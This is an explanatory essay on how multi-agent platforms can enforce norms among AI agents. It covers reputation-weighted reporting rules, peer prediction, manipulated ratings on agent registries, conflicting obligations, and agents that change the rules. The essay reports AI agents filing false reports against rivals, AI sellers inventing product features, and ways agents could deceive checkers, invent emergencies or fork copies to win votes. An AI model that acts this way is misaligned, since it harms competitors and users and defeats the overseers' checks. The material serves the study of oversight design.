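The simplest rule, called Naive, accepts every report. The second, Checked, has a small language model verify each report. This checker reads the reporter's reason and the target's visible actions from the last three rounds, and the system removes the target only if the checker finds a clear violation. Checking screens out many false reports, but every report now requires a check, and an agent whose report fails can try again in the next round. If the checker accepts one false report in ten, an innocent agent that a rival reports in all 15 rounds has about a 21% chance of surviving.

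**Backfire** stops these repeated attempts by removing the reporter whenever the checker rejects a report. But it treats an honest mistake the same as a malicious accusation, and it also punishes reporters for the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects one accurate report in ten, an honest agent that files 15 accurate reports has the same 21% chance of surviving. The agent would be safer reporting nothing and leaving the job to others.

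**RepVote** keeps a record of each reporter's reliability and removes nobody for a false report. After *v* reports that the checker accepted and *f* that it rejected, an agent's reputation is

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the system runs a check once that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the agent's reputation falls to 0.5, and its next report no longer triggers a check by itself. As a result, the system runs fewer checks in response to reports from unreliable agents.

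An agent can get around this rule by mixing false reports with accurate ones. Its reputation stays at 2/3 or above as long as *v* is at least 2*f*, so two accurate reports offset each false one. Counting each false report three times would raise that number to six, but an agent willing to file that many could continue indefinitely.

**EscRepVote** removes this option by making each false report cost more than the one before. The first counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. For an agent with four accurate and four false reports, the calculations are:

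- with equal weights, (2 + 4) / (3 + 4 + 4) = 6/11, or about 0.55
- with triple weight on false reports, 6 / (3 + 4 + 12) = 6/19, or about 0.32
- with escalation, 6 / (3 + 4 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 12) = 6/37, or about 0.16

The table shows what happens as such an agent continues. The last column gives the largest number of false reports an agent can make out of 300 without its reputation falling below 2/3.

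| Weight on false reports | Four of each | Eight of each | Long run, half false | False reports among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (RepVote) | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 100 |
| Triple | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 42 |
| Triple and escalating (EscRepVote) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 | 9 |

Escalation eventually silences honest agents too. If the checker rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, its reputation is about 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.55 after 40 and 0.36 after 100. This may not matter much over fifteen rounds. A system that runs for months would probably have to let old errors expire, which would also clear the record of an abuser who waits long enough.

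### Which rule worked best?

Ye and Steinhardt score each rule by comparing the share of violators it removes with the share of compliant agents it removes over the whole run. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 means the rule removed about twice as many violators as random removal would have for the same losses among compliant agents. They tested the rules in 12 conditions, one for each combination of the three settings and the four kinds of non-compliant agent.

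Naive scored below 1 in five conditions. Checked did at least as well as Naive in every condition and was the best rule in two, both with agents told only to win. Backfire came first in five conditions, more than any other rule, and reached 6.83 against chatbots explicitly told to misuse reports. Those agents filed so many false reports that the rule quickly removed them. But against fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire scored 0.72, worse than random and the lowest score of any rule in any condition. Agents that misuse reports less often are harder to catch this way, and the rule still removes honest agents for their mistakes.

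RepVote had the highest single score, 7.65, with fine-tuned agents in the fishery, but EscRepVote beat it in 10 of the 12 conditions. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 conditions and never scored below 1.77. It needed less checking than Checked in eight conditions but 71% more in another. Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to a designer who does not know what kind of bad agents to expect.

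Scores vary a lot between runs, so the exact rankings deserve less weight than EscRepVote's consistency. In a separate test of the same version with four seeds instead of eight, EscRepVote's score fell from 3.93 to 3.13 against chatbots told only to win and rose from 2.76 to 3.40 against fine-tuned marketers. Many of the gaps between rules are smaller than these changes.

### What the simulations leave out

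The simulated populations contain only two kinds of agent, in equal numbers. A real agent might report honestly for months and lie only about its main competitor. EscRepVote limits how often an agent can lie this way, but one false report may be enough to serve its purpose.

The checker can make mistakes, and no agent in the experiment tried to deceive it. The checker reads the reason that accompanies each report, so an agent could try to deceive it there. If the checker accepts a false report, the system removes an innocent agent and raises the accuser's reputation.

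Permanent removal was also the only sanction. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that temporary suspension or lower visibility would make mistakes less harmful, though they would deter less. Milder sanctions would also reduce the gain from a false report, because the reported competitor would come back.

Removed agents could not return under new names, and no agent could run several accounts. Either ability would help an abuser. An agent with a reputation of 0.16 could open a new account and start again at 2/3. It could also run five accounts at 0.16, which together have enough weight to trigger a check.

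### Rewarding honest reports without a checker

Some designs try to do without a checker altogether. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the system scores a report by how well it predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer, as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains. Suppose 20% of posts break a norm, and each reviewer sees a violation in 80% of the bad posts and 10% of the sound ones. The scheme could then work as follows:

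1. A reviewer who sees a violation should expect a second reviewer to report one with probability 0.57. For a reviewer who sees none, the probability is 0.14.
2. The system treats the first reviewer's report as one of these two forecasts. It pays 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, counting the second reviewer's report as 1 for a violation and 0 for none.
3. If the second reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw nothing wrong earns 0.88 on average for saying so and 0.70 for a false report.

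A reviewer earns about 0.185 more here by reporting honestly, even though nobody finds out whether the post broke the norm. But if the reviewer would gain 10 from a false report that removes a competitor, the payments would have to be about 54 times as large to keep the reviewer honest.

Reviewers can also earn more by all saying "no violation" every time. Each then earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when they all report honestly. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that such uninformative equilibria are a general weakness of the method. The score must also depend on what the reviewer saw. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an attempt to reward honest grading that failed because the score did not depend on what the grader saw.

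*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. One model predicts another's answer to a question twice, with and without seeing a third model's answer. The difference between the two predictions indicates how informative the third model's answer was.

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which AI sellers under competitive pressure invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, despite being told to be honest. The platform cannot check the sellers' claims, so it relies on customer complaints instead. It tolerates a complaint rate of up to about 7.5%, slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and lowers a seller's rating in proportion to any excess.

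The penalty is heavier for trusted sellers, because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine these sellers' claims less closely and so complain less often when misled. With the settings they chose, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with the lowest rating. In the simulations, this rule protected honest sellers and reduced the sales of dishonest ones. Sellers became more honest when the platform also prompted them, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what might have caused it.

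Wrong complaints in this model are innocent mistakes by satisfied buyers. If competitors could also complain, they would only have to push an honest seller's complaint rate above 7.5%. Because trusted sellers face a heavier penalty, the best-rated ones would be the most rewarding targets.

### Ratings on live registries

No published study seems to have measured false reports on a live platform for AI agents. The closest evidence concerns ratings, which can have a similar effect if agents refuse to deal with anyone who has a low score. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registries where agents can look up and rate one another. It covers all the feedback on three public blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

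Almost anyone can rate an agent in these registries without having dealt with it. Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of these checks on the three main networks. The only firm restriction bars owners and operators from rating their own agents, and they can evade it by opening a new account.

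A single rating can ruin an agent's score, because the registry's own summary is a plain average and rating values have practically no limits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would help, but most agents have so few that a single rating would still matter. For example, one zero would lower the average of an agent with four ratings from 95 to 76. Submitting a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

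Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's account. They flagged 59% of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74% on Ethereum and 91% on Base for sharing a funding source. Without the flagged reviewers' feedback, 78% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have had no ratings left, compared with 16% on Ethereum. Shared funding is indirect evidence of coordination, since unrelated customers of one exchange could also appear connected.

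The flagged ratings do not look mainly like attacks on competitors. Among agents that also had other ratings, they raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. But most ratings on BNB Smart Chain were between 70 and 80 and appeared to be automated, so they would have lowered the score of any agent that other reviewers rated higher, even if nobody meant to harm it.

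So far, little money depends on these scores. On Base, the median agent whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70. But the stakes could rise quickly. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an AI buyer that bases its payments directly on such a score may risk any amount, since the registry sets no limit.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, asking for evidence of a real interaction, and limiting the influence of each source of funds. They also want a score to cost more to change when more value depends on it.

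### Do agents report violations at all?

On Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, the larger problem seems to be that agents rarely judge one another. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 40 days of activity and found only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Posts received 19,340 downvotes and about 3.2 million upvotes. On Reddit, which has a similar voting system, downvotes typically make up 10% to 20% of votes. An agent's score on Moltbook was also almost unrelated to its activity, and the highest-scoring agent had written four posts.

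Agents did complain about a token-trading scheme that flooded the site with automated posts, which made up 96% of all posts on one day in February. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to such trading, and 305 of these were complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached. But the scheme produced roughly 600,000 posts in all, and complaining about posts does not remove them.

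Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did. They identified both by keywords, such as "run" or "must" for instructions and "unsafe" or "risky" for warnings. This method does not show whether a warning was justified or whether anyone heeded it. People may also have written or prompted some of the content on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, concludes that humans were overwhelmingly behind the stories that made the site famous, such as those about agents founding religions.

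Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the lack of votes to the agents' instructions. Every half hour or so, an agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it. Commenting was on the list from early on, but voting appeared only as general advice, which agents ignored. When the platform turned such advice into an explicit step, the agents followed it. Ye and Steinhardt's chatbots likewise rarely considered reporting until they received a reminder.

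A platform could therefore probably get many more reports by making review a required step. Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent's actions every few rounds to stay on the platform. Random assignment would also make it harder for an agent to single out its closest competitor, if the platform gave these reviews more weight than voluntary reports.

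## What if an agent's obligations conflict?

A platform that requires AI agents to report violations can leave some of them with obligations they cannot all meet. Suppose an agent manages a client's private messages and finds evidence of fraud in them. Reporting the fraud would break its duty of confidentiality, and keeping quiet would break its duty to report. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues) defines a conflict as a situation where fulfilling one norm violates another.

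### What counts as a conflict

An agent's obligations conflict when it cannot comply with all of them. An obligation can be expensive without creating a conflict. For example, a passenger who can barely afford a train ticket can still comply by buying one or staying off the train.

Some norms, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after an agent has broken another norm. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give the example of a house that must have no dog, must have a warning sign if there is a dog, and must have no sign if there is no dog. The rules look contradictory once there is a dog, but the owner could have followed all of them by not having one. An enforcer's duty to punish likewise begins only when somebody else has violated a norm.

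Many researchers also count a clash between a prohibition and a permission as a conflict. Santos and colleagues report a narrower view, in which this is only an inconsistency because the agent can avoid a violation by not using the permission. Detective control fails only when every option open to the agent violates a norm.

### Why larger sanctions do not help

A delivery robot might be subject to two norms. Norm A requires it to deliver on time, and norm B, which is more serious, forbids it to enter a safety zone. One day the only route that would get it there on time runs through the zone.

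| | Fine | Chance of detection | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm A: deliver on time | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Norm B: stay out of the zone | 50 | 10% | 5 |

A selfish robot drives through the zone because that costs it 4 less on average than being late. Doubling both fines raises the expected sanctions to 18 for lateness and 10 for entering the zone, so the robot makes the same choice. With the original fines, the designer could change that choice by raising the fine for entering the zone above 90 or detecting more than 18% of entries. Cutting the fine for lateness below about 5.6 would also work, but robots would then have less reason to be punctual on ordinary days.

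Better enforcement of one norm can therefore cause violations of another. If customers reported only 40% of late deliveries, the robot's average penalty for a late delivery would be 4, and it would stay out of the zone. A designer who improves the monitoring of deadlines could cause robots to enter the zone without changing the safety rule.

Even when the fines favour the right choice, the robot still breaks a norm and may pay a fine for a violation it could not avoid. Sanctions can be more useful if the agent helps to create the conflict, because they can discourage it from taking on incompatible obligations. Pigozzi and van der Torre mention someone who has promised both to finish a paper by the end of the day and to have dinner with a friend. A robot that expects to lose 9 by being late has a similar choice, and a reason to refuse a second delivery in the same hour if the job pays only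 3.

Santos and colleagues describe two designs for software agents, ANA and NBDI, that settle conflicts by a similar calculation. The agent adds up what it gains from keeping the first norm and breaking the second, including rewards and punishments, and compares the total with that of doing the reverse. These agents would follow a designer's badly set fines, just as the robot does. A respectful agent would not, but it would still have to know which norm matters more.

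### Enforcers with conflicting duties

Conflicts can also stop an enforcer from doing its job. Suppose the agent with the client's messages faces a fine of 20 for either breaking confidentiality or failing to report the fraud. The client will probably work out who reported it, so a breach of confidentiality has a 90% chance of detection. Nobody else knows what the agent read, so a failure to report has only a 5% chance. The expected fine is 18 for reporting and 1 for staying silent, so a selfish agent stays silent.

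This lowers the chance of an honest report in the four-step formula. If 30% of the reports in the original example depended on confidential material and were no longer sent, the reporting rate would fall from 80% to 56%, and the sanction needed would rise from about 79 to about 113.

Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a real case involving SWIFT, the international money transfer network. American anti-terror laws required SWIFT to disclose certain information about its customers, while European law forbade the disclosure. Higher penalties on either side could have changed which law SWIFT broke, but it would still have had to break one.

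### Finding conflicts before they arise

A designer who finds a conflict early can change the norms before any agent has to choose. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, compare a prohibition with an obligation or permission by asking three questions:

1. Can both norms apply to the same agent, in the same role, performing the same action?
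2. Do the details of the action overlap, such as the places or amounts that each norm covers?
3. Are both norms in force at the same time?

If all three answers are yes, the norms conflict. In one example, a norm requires an agent to deploy a sensor on a grid where the first coordinate is between 10 and 50 and the second is between 5 and 45. Another norm forbids deploying it where the first coordinate is between 5 and 60 and the second is between 15 and 40. The two areas overlap where the first coordinate is between 10 and 50 and the second is between 15 and 40.

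An agent can sometimes satisfy both an obligation and a prohibition that overlap. If the obligation requires a sensor at every position in its area, the agent cannot comply with both norms. But if one position is enough, the agent can comply with both by choosing a second coordinate of 10. A designer who treats every overlap as a conflict may weaken a prohibition unnecessarily.

Software can detect some other conflicts only if it has information about how actions relate to one another. Vasconcelos and colleagues imagine a military commander who must evacuate stranded aid workers. The commander's team is forbidden to fly helicopters in bad weather, and it is also forbidden to share intelligence from its drones. No norm mentions both evacuation and flying, so the software needs a description of evacuation as gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter and lifting people out. It can then detect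 that, in bad weather, the duty to evacuate conflicts with the ban on flying. The commander could ask for help from a partner team with helicopters elsewhere, but that team would need the intelligence that the commander's team is forbidden to share.

In their survey, Santos and colleagues found that every method for detecting indirect conflicts relied on the designer to specify the relationships involved. They also found that every method compared norms two at a time, which can miss a conflict among three. For example, an agent might have two hours to complete three one-hour tasks. It can complete any two, so checking each pair reveals no conflict, but it cannot complete all three.

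Designers also have to decide which situations to check for conflicts. Two norms may conflict only when their conditions hold at the same time. Pigozzi and van der Torre suggest that requiring norms never to conflict in any situation may be too strict. Checking only the situations the rule-makers foresaw is more practical, but can miss unexpected combinations of those situations.

### Ranking the norms

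Once a designer knows about a conflict, the simplest remedy is to decide which norm wins. Lawyers have three traditional principles for this, and software designers have borrowed them:

- **Authority** (*lex superior*): the norm from the higher authority wins. This did not help SWIFT, because neither the United States nor Europe had authority over the other.
- **Date** (*lex posterior*): the newer norm wins. Santos and colleagues describe a system called OWL-POLAR that uses this principle only when both norms come from the same authority, because comparing dates across authorities can mislead. Even within one authority, a minor rule issued yesterday could override an old and important safety rule.
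- **Specificity** (*lex specialis*): the more specific norm wins. A rule that lets people eat asparagus with their fingers overrides a general rule against eating with fingers. The principle gives no answer for the delivery robot, because neither of its norms is an exception to the other.

The principles can also disagree. The newest norm may come from the lowest authority, so the designer has to rank the principles too.

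Sometimes neither of two conflicting obligations ranks above the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre give the example of an agent who has equal obligations to identical twins but can fulfil only one. They also cite the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the resistance to the German occupation, two duties that may not be comparable.

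When an agent's obligations conflict, the system can keep only the duties that don't depend on how the conflict is resolved. It finds every set of norms that the agent could satisfy together and that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, then keeps the duties that all these sets require. Suppose a company must disclose a customer's data, must not disclose it, and must log the request. One set requires disclosure and logging, and the other requires secrecy and logging, so the system keeps only the duty to log. The company no longer faces an impossible demand, but it gets no guidance about disclosure.

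### Narrowing one norm

Ranking can discard more of a norm than necessary. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead remove only the part that causes the conflict. In the sensor example, they cut the overlap out of the prohibition, which still forbids deploying the sensor where the first coordinate is between 5 and 10 or between 50 and 60.

The prohibition still loses nearly three-quarters of its area, so a small change in wording can remove much of a norm's protection. The system must also decide which norm to narrow. Vasconcelos and colleagues let the designer set a policy for this, based for example on date or authority, so their procedure has the same weaknesses as ranking. If no policy applies, it narrows the newer norm.

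Each cut can also split a norm into several pieces, and the system must check every piece against the remaining norms. If a new norm conflicts with ten existing norms that each have three conditions, it could split into 3¹⁰, or 59,049, pieces. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and suggest limiting the number of pieces or dividing the norms among separate activities. To undo the cuts caused by a norm that is later repealed, the system has to replay the additions that came after that norm, this time without it. The method does not handle conditional norms, such as a duty to pay that begins only when an agent agrees to buy something, although the paper sketches an extension.

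For the rescue, the software can propose an exception that lets the commander fly to the workers' location, or one that allows sharing intelligence about that location with one contact in the partner team. The commander still has to choose which risk to take. A similar exception could let an agent tell one named authority about fraud revealed in private messages, while keeping the messages secret from everyone else.

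An agent can sometimes escape a conflict without any change to the norms. OWL-POLAR can search for a plan that causes one of the conflicting norms to expire. For example, if the robot's deadline no longer applies once the customer agrees to wait, the robot can ask the customer to wait. The search can take a lot of computation, and such a plan may not exist.

### Judging the violation afterwards

Designers will not foresee every conflict. In *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013) call conflicting norms a key reason to leave norms breakable, so that agents can choose between them case by case. The institution then has to consider an agent's reasons when it judges that choice, or it will treat a violation forced by conflicting norms like an ordinary one.

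Slavkovik and colleagues propose an architecture for doing this in three stages: the institution monitors what happened, classifies any violation, and then responds. The norms determine whether an agent has committed a violation, while a separate policy determines the sanction and the reasons that can reduce or cancel it. An institution can therefore forgive a violation without changing the norm or deleting the violation from its records.

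Forgiving a violation is easier to audit than narrowing the norm, because the violation stays on record. If the institution exempts emergencies from a speed limit, a speeding ambulance no longer appears in its records as a violator. If it waives the fine instead, an auditor can count the waivers and investigate any increase.

The architecture distinguishes four types of deliberate violation, which Slavkovik and colleagues call disobedience:

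| Type | Attitude to being seen | Reason offered | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Prefers to hide | No valid justification | Sanction, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |
| Justified exception | Indifferent | Why there should be no sanction | Record the violation, but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Acts openly and accepts the sanction | Why the norm should change | Sanction, and record the protest for those who revise the norms |
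| Trolling | Acts openly and wants the sanction | None | Sanction, and exclude from decisions about reform |

One example of a troll is a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter to the rich. Unintentional violations are a separate category, and the usual response to them is a milder sanction and better information about the norms.

An agent can also give different kinds of reasons for a violation. It can offer a justification, arguing that it should not be sanctioned, an excuse, arguing that obeying was outside its control, or an explanation of how the violation happened. A conflict of obligations doesn't fit neatly into one category. The robot could not have kept both norms, which sounds like an excuse, but it chose which one to break, which calls for a justification. The difference matters because the classifier treats a valid excuse as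 a sign that the violation was unintentional. An agent in a conflict should probably have to justify its choice, since otherwise it could break the more serious norm and plead that some violation was unavoidable.

### A taxi with a sick passenger

Slavkovik and colleagues use the example of a driverless taxi that speeds through a 50 km/h zone because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The case would go through the architecture as follows:

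1. The institution opens a case and works out which norms applied. If the norms already gave emergencies priority over the speed limit, the limit would not apply and the taxi would have complied. Suppose they did not, so the taxi committed a violation.
2. The institution gathers evidence, such as sensor data and witness reports, along with the taxi's own account and its justification. If something is missing or inconsistent, it tries to resolve the problem before going further.
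3. It checks the justification. At a minimum, the claim must be relevant to the violation and consistent with the taxi's account, and no highly reliable evidence may contradict it.
4. It checks whether the policy on sanctions allows a waiver in these circumstances. If so, it records a justified exception and cancels or reduces the fine. The speed limit stays the same.

In another of their examples, the taxi speeds on a clear, dry road just to arrive sooner. It has no justification, so the institution classifies the violation as direct disobedience and fines the taxi. Direct disobedience is also the default when a violation fits no other type, so an agent cannot escape the fine just by offering a reason.

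### What if the taxi invents an emergency?

A selfish taxi on the clear road has a reason to claim that its passenger was ill. If seat sensors show that the taxi was empty, the institution will reject the claim. If the taxi carried a healthy passenger, there may be no evidence either way, in which case the claim can pass the minimum check.

Suppose the fine is 100, cameras catch half of all speeding taxis, and a faster trip is worth 20 to the operator. Without waivers, the expected fine for speeding is 50, so a selfish taxi obeys the limit. If the institution accepts 70% of false emergency claims, the expected fine falls to 15, and the taxi speeds on every trip. The fine deters speeding only if the institution accepts fewer than 60% of false claims.

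Honest taxis need waivers too. Without one, a selfish operator would lose 30 on average by rushing a sick passenger to hospital, unless it valued the passenger's health. If the institution accepts 90% of genuine claims, the expected fine falls to 5 and the trip is worthwhile.

The design puts a taxi whose claim is rejected in the same category as one that made no claim, so a taxi loses nothing by inventing a story unless the policy adds a penalty. In the example, an extra penalty of just over 33 for each rejected claim would restore deterrence, even if 70% of false claims still succeeded. Honest taxis whose claims the institution wrongly rejected would also pay it, but an honest taxi's expected cost would rise only from 5 to about 6.7. The institution could also ask the hospital whether the passenger arrived, which would provide evidence the taxi does not control.

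Slavkovik and colleagues present no implementation or experiment, so nobody knows how many false claims such a system would accept. They also admit that the design implicitly assumes an infallible institution. If later evidence changes a classification, the institution must record the change, but agents have no procedure for contesting a decision. The researchers leave such a procedure to future work.

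This assumption removes most of the problems that make detective control unreliable. If it fails, a lazy official could accept every claimed emergency without checking, and a corrupt one could sell waivers. The records would at least show who approved each waiver, whereas a bribe to ignore a violation may leave no trace.

The architecture also leaves out whistleblowing, because Slavkovik and colleagues consider it specific to privacy. The design therefore does not cover the agent that found fraud in private messages. That agent may want to report anonymously, which would make it hard to match a justification to the agent that broke confidentiality.

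### A duty to break the norm

Waiving a sanction lets an agent break a norm, but Singh and Singh argue that an agent sometimes ought to break one. In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), they write that responsible agents must respect norms but also deviate from them when blind obedience may lead to worse outcomes. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, Singh and Singh hold that an agent has a duty to violate a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to serve.

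For example, a robot guide dog's user tells it to cross because the light is green, but the dog detects a car running the red light and moves away from the road. The norm of obeying the user is meant to help the user travel safely, but obeying here would put the user in danger. Derakhshan and colleagues give an example with no competing norm, in which a landslip blocks a British driver's side of the road. It would be absurd for the driver to hit the obstacle or wait for its removal instead of carefully driving past on the right.

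Bench-Capon and Modgil likewise argue in *When and How to Violate Norms* that agents must be able to violate norms when appropriate. In a longer treatment, Bench-Capon adds that an agent needs an acceptable set of values, ranked in an acceptable order, and must decide how to violate the norm. The driver at the landslip, for instance, should slow down and watch for oncoming cars.

Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish acceptable violations from required ones. Breaking a norm is acceptable if the reasons for breaking it are at least as strong as the reasons against, and required if the reasons against obeying it are stronger than the reasons for obeying it. In their example, an activist considers posting images for breast cancer education on a platform that bans nudity. The reasons for posting total 8 and those against total 3, so posting is acceptable. The reasons against obeying the ban total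 5 and those for obeying it total 4, so posting is also required.

These weights are only illustrative, and the second result is close. The wish to avoid a ban contributes 2 of the 4 points in favour of obeying. If a harsher sanction raised that contribution to 3, posting would still be acceptable but no longer required. An agent that reasons this way therefore still responds to sanctions, but weighs them with its other reasons.

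A duty to violate a norm is hard to enforce by detection. A speed camera can catch a taxi that speeds, but not one that keeps to the limit while its passenger's condition worsens. The institution would have to find out about the emergency some other way and then prove that the taxi knew of it. The duty also gives a selfish agent another excuse, since it can describe almost any profitable violation as serving the norm's purpose. For violations that Baum and colleagues want blocked in advance, such as fraud, a designer may prefer not to let the agent judge whether a violation is justified.

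## What if agents can change the rules?

Waiving a taxi's speeding fine leaves the speed limit unchanged. An agent that can raise the limit does not need a waiver, because driving at that speed is no longer a violation. It avoids the fine even if the camera works, its records are accurate and the inspector is honest.

Researchers in the field have treated agents' power to change norms as part of their subject from the start. Under the 2005 workshop's definition, agents can break norms, and the normative system specifies "how and in which extent the agents can modify the norms". *Ten Challenges for Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) quotes this definition alongside the 2007 one, which lists mechanisms to create and modify norms.

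### Why give agents this power?

Unforeseen cases are a reason to let agents change norms as well as break them, especially in an open system that anyone can join. Boella and colleagues discuss virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users invent objects and abilities that no existing norm covers. New technology causes the same problem elsewhere. For example, someone had to decide whether a digital signature counts as a handwritten one. Boella and colleagues propose giving certain agents the authority to make such decisions.

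Communities also need to remove old norms, because they tend to make too many and every norm takes resources to communicate, maintain and enforce. Boella and colleagues therefore want tools that help agents recognise redundant norms. They suggest that when violations of a norm increase, the community should typically change or remove the norm instead of enforcing it harder.

That advice is risky if agents know about it, because members who want a norm repealed can break it more often. Violations also rise when inspectors get lazy or take bribes, and then the enforcement is at fault. A community should find out why violations are rising before it repeals the norm.

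### Five ways to escape a sanction

Suppose members of a file-sharing community download files from one another's computers. A norm forbids sending more than 100 requests an hour to any one machine, because an overloaded machine is slow for everybody else. A violator gains 20 by overloading a machine. The community detects half of all violations and fines each of those 50, so the expected sanction is 25, which is more than the gain, and selfish members comply.

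One member wants to send 300 requests an hour and has some influence over the rules. It could use that influence in five ways.

| Route | Example | Expected sanction for 300 requests | Still a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | 25 | Yes |
| Repeal or weaken the norm | The limit rises to 300 | 0 | No |
| Add a permission | Members making backups may exceed the limit | 0 for backups | Not for backups |
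| Change what counts as a violation | A bundle of 50 files counts as one request | 0 | No |
| Lower the sanction | The fine falls to 30 | 15 | Yes |
| Change the enforcer | A new monitor catches one violation in five | 10 | Yes |

All five make overloading profitable, but some are easier to notice than others. Anyone can see that the limit has tripled. The new definition of a request leaves the limit at 100, so a member would have to work out that 100 requests can now fetch 5,000 files. A new monitor leaves the text of the rules unchanged.

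Respectful members would still obey with a lower fine or a different monitor, because overloading would still be a violation. They lose that reason to avoid overloading once the community makes it legal. The records also become misleading, because they show violations falling to zero while machines slow down.

A larger fine does not make rule changes less attractive. Once the fine is high enough to deter the member, legalising an overload is worth 20 to the member whether the fine is 50 or 5,000. If campaigning for the change costs 200, the member gains only if it then overloads more than ten times. Rule changes therefore suit agents that expect to break the same norm many times, while an agent planning a single violation would do better to hide it.

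### Which acts count as a change of law?

Most of the norms discussed so far are regulative: they set what agents must or may do. A constitutive norm defines what something counts as within the system. For example, the community might have a constitutive norm that 60 votes from its 100 members count as a repeal. Without those votes, a message announcing that the limit has gone does not repeal it.

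Constitutive norms can therefore restrict who changes the rules, but agents may also try to change these norms. An agent that controls what counts as a vote, or who counts as a member, can control the other rules too. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for long simulations with AI agents, gives its agents a constitution that they can amend. A proposal passes if at least 70% of all agents vote for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

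The constitution also allows agents to "fork", or split into copies. If every copy had a vote, six agents out of ten could reach 70% by making four copies, which would give them ten of 14 votes, or 71%. Human online communities have a similar weakness. Boella and colleagues mention troublemakers in one online game who kept many spare accounts and used them to disrupt other players' houses. If accounts could vote, troublemakers could also use spare ones to change the rules.

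### Predicting how members will respond

A legislator can check a proposed norm by predicting how agents would behave under it. In Boella and van der Torre's *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, agents first negotiate a shared goal, then a norm to achieve it, including sanctions or rewards. Finally, they accept the norm only if it is stable (agents will follow it) and effective (following it gives them what they wanted).

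Two members of the file-sharing community illustrate this. If both download lightly, each gets 3. If one downloads heavily and the other lightly, the heavy user gets 5 and the light user gets 0. If both download heavily, each gets 1. Without a norm, both choose heavy use because each gets more that way whatever the other does.

1. They agree on a goal, which is that each should get at least 3.
2. They negotiate a norm requiring light use, with a sanction for heavy use.
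3. They test the norm. It is effective, because both get 3 if they obey. It is stable only if the expected sanction is above 2, since breaking the norm while the other obeys would otherwise pay at least as much as obeying.

A member who hopes to keep downloading heavily could support the norm but bargain the expected sanction down to 1.5. Heavy use would then earn 3.5, so the norm would fail the test. But the members have to predict both the chance and the size of a sanction, and the member who wants a weak norm has an incentive to exaggerate how well the monitoring works.

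Boella and van der Torre also discuss a model by Conte and colleagues, in which an agent refuses to recognise a norm if it believes the issuer made it only for private benefit. This protects agents against self-serving obligations, but much less against self-serving repeals, because a repeal gives agents nothing to obey.

### Limits on each change

A designer can also limit how far agents may change the rules while the system is running. In one such design, agents follow fixed procedures to propose, decide on and make changes. The designer represents each possible set of rules as a point in a space, so software can measure how far a proposal would move the system. The designer also considers how the change would affect the system's performance. The system restricts changes that do not meet its criteria.

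The effect of a distance limit depends on where the distance is measured from. Suppose the file-sharing community starts with a request limit of 100 and lets members raise it by up to 10% of its current value each month. After a year of maximum increases, the limit would be about 314, and every step would have been within the rules. Measuring from the original limit instead would prevent this drift, but it would also prevent the community from raising the limit enough when its machines become ten times as fast.

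### Sanctions that adjust themselves

Another option is to let software make the changes, as in Dell'Anna and colleagues' proposal to revise sanctions while the system runs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A monitor records whether agents obey each norm, under what conditions, and whether the system meets its goals.
2. A statistical model called a Bayesian network estimates how likely the system is to meet its goals when agents obey or violate each norm.
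3. If that likelihood is too low, the software finds the conditions with the worst results and decides whether violations of each norm should fall or rise. They may need to rise because some norms do harm when everybody obeys them.
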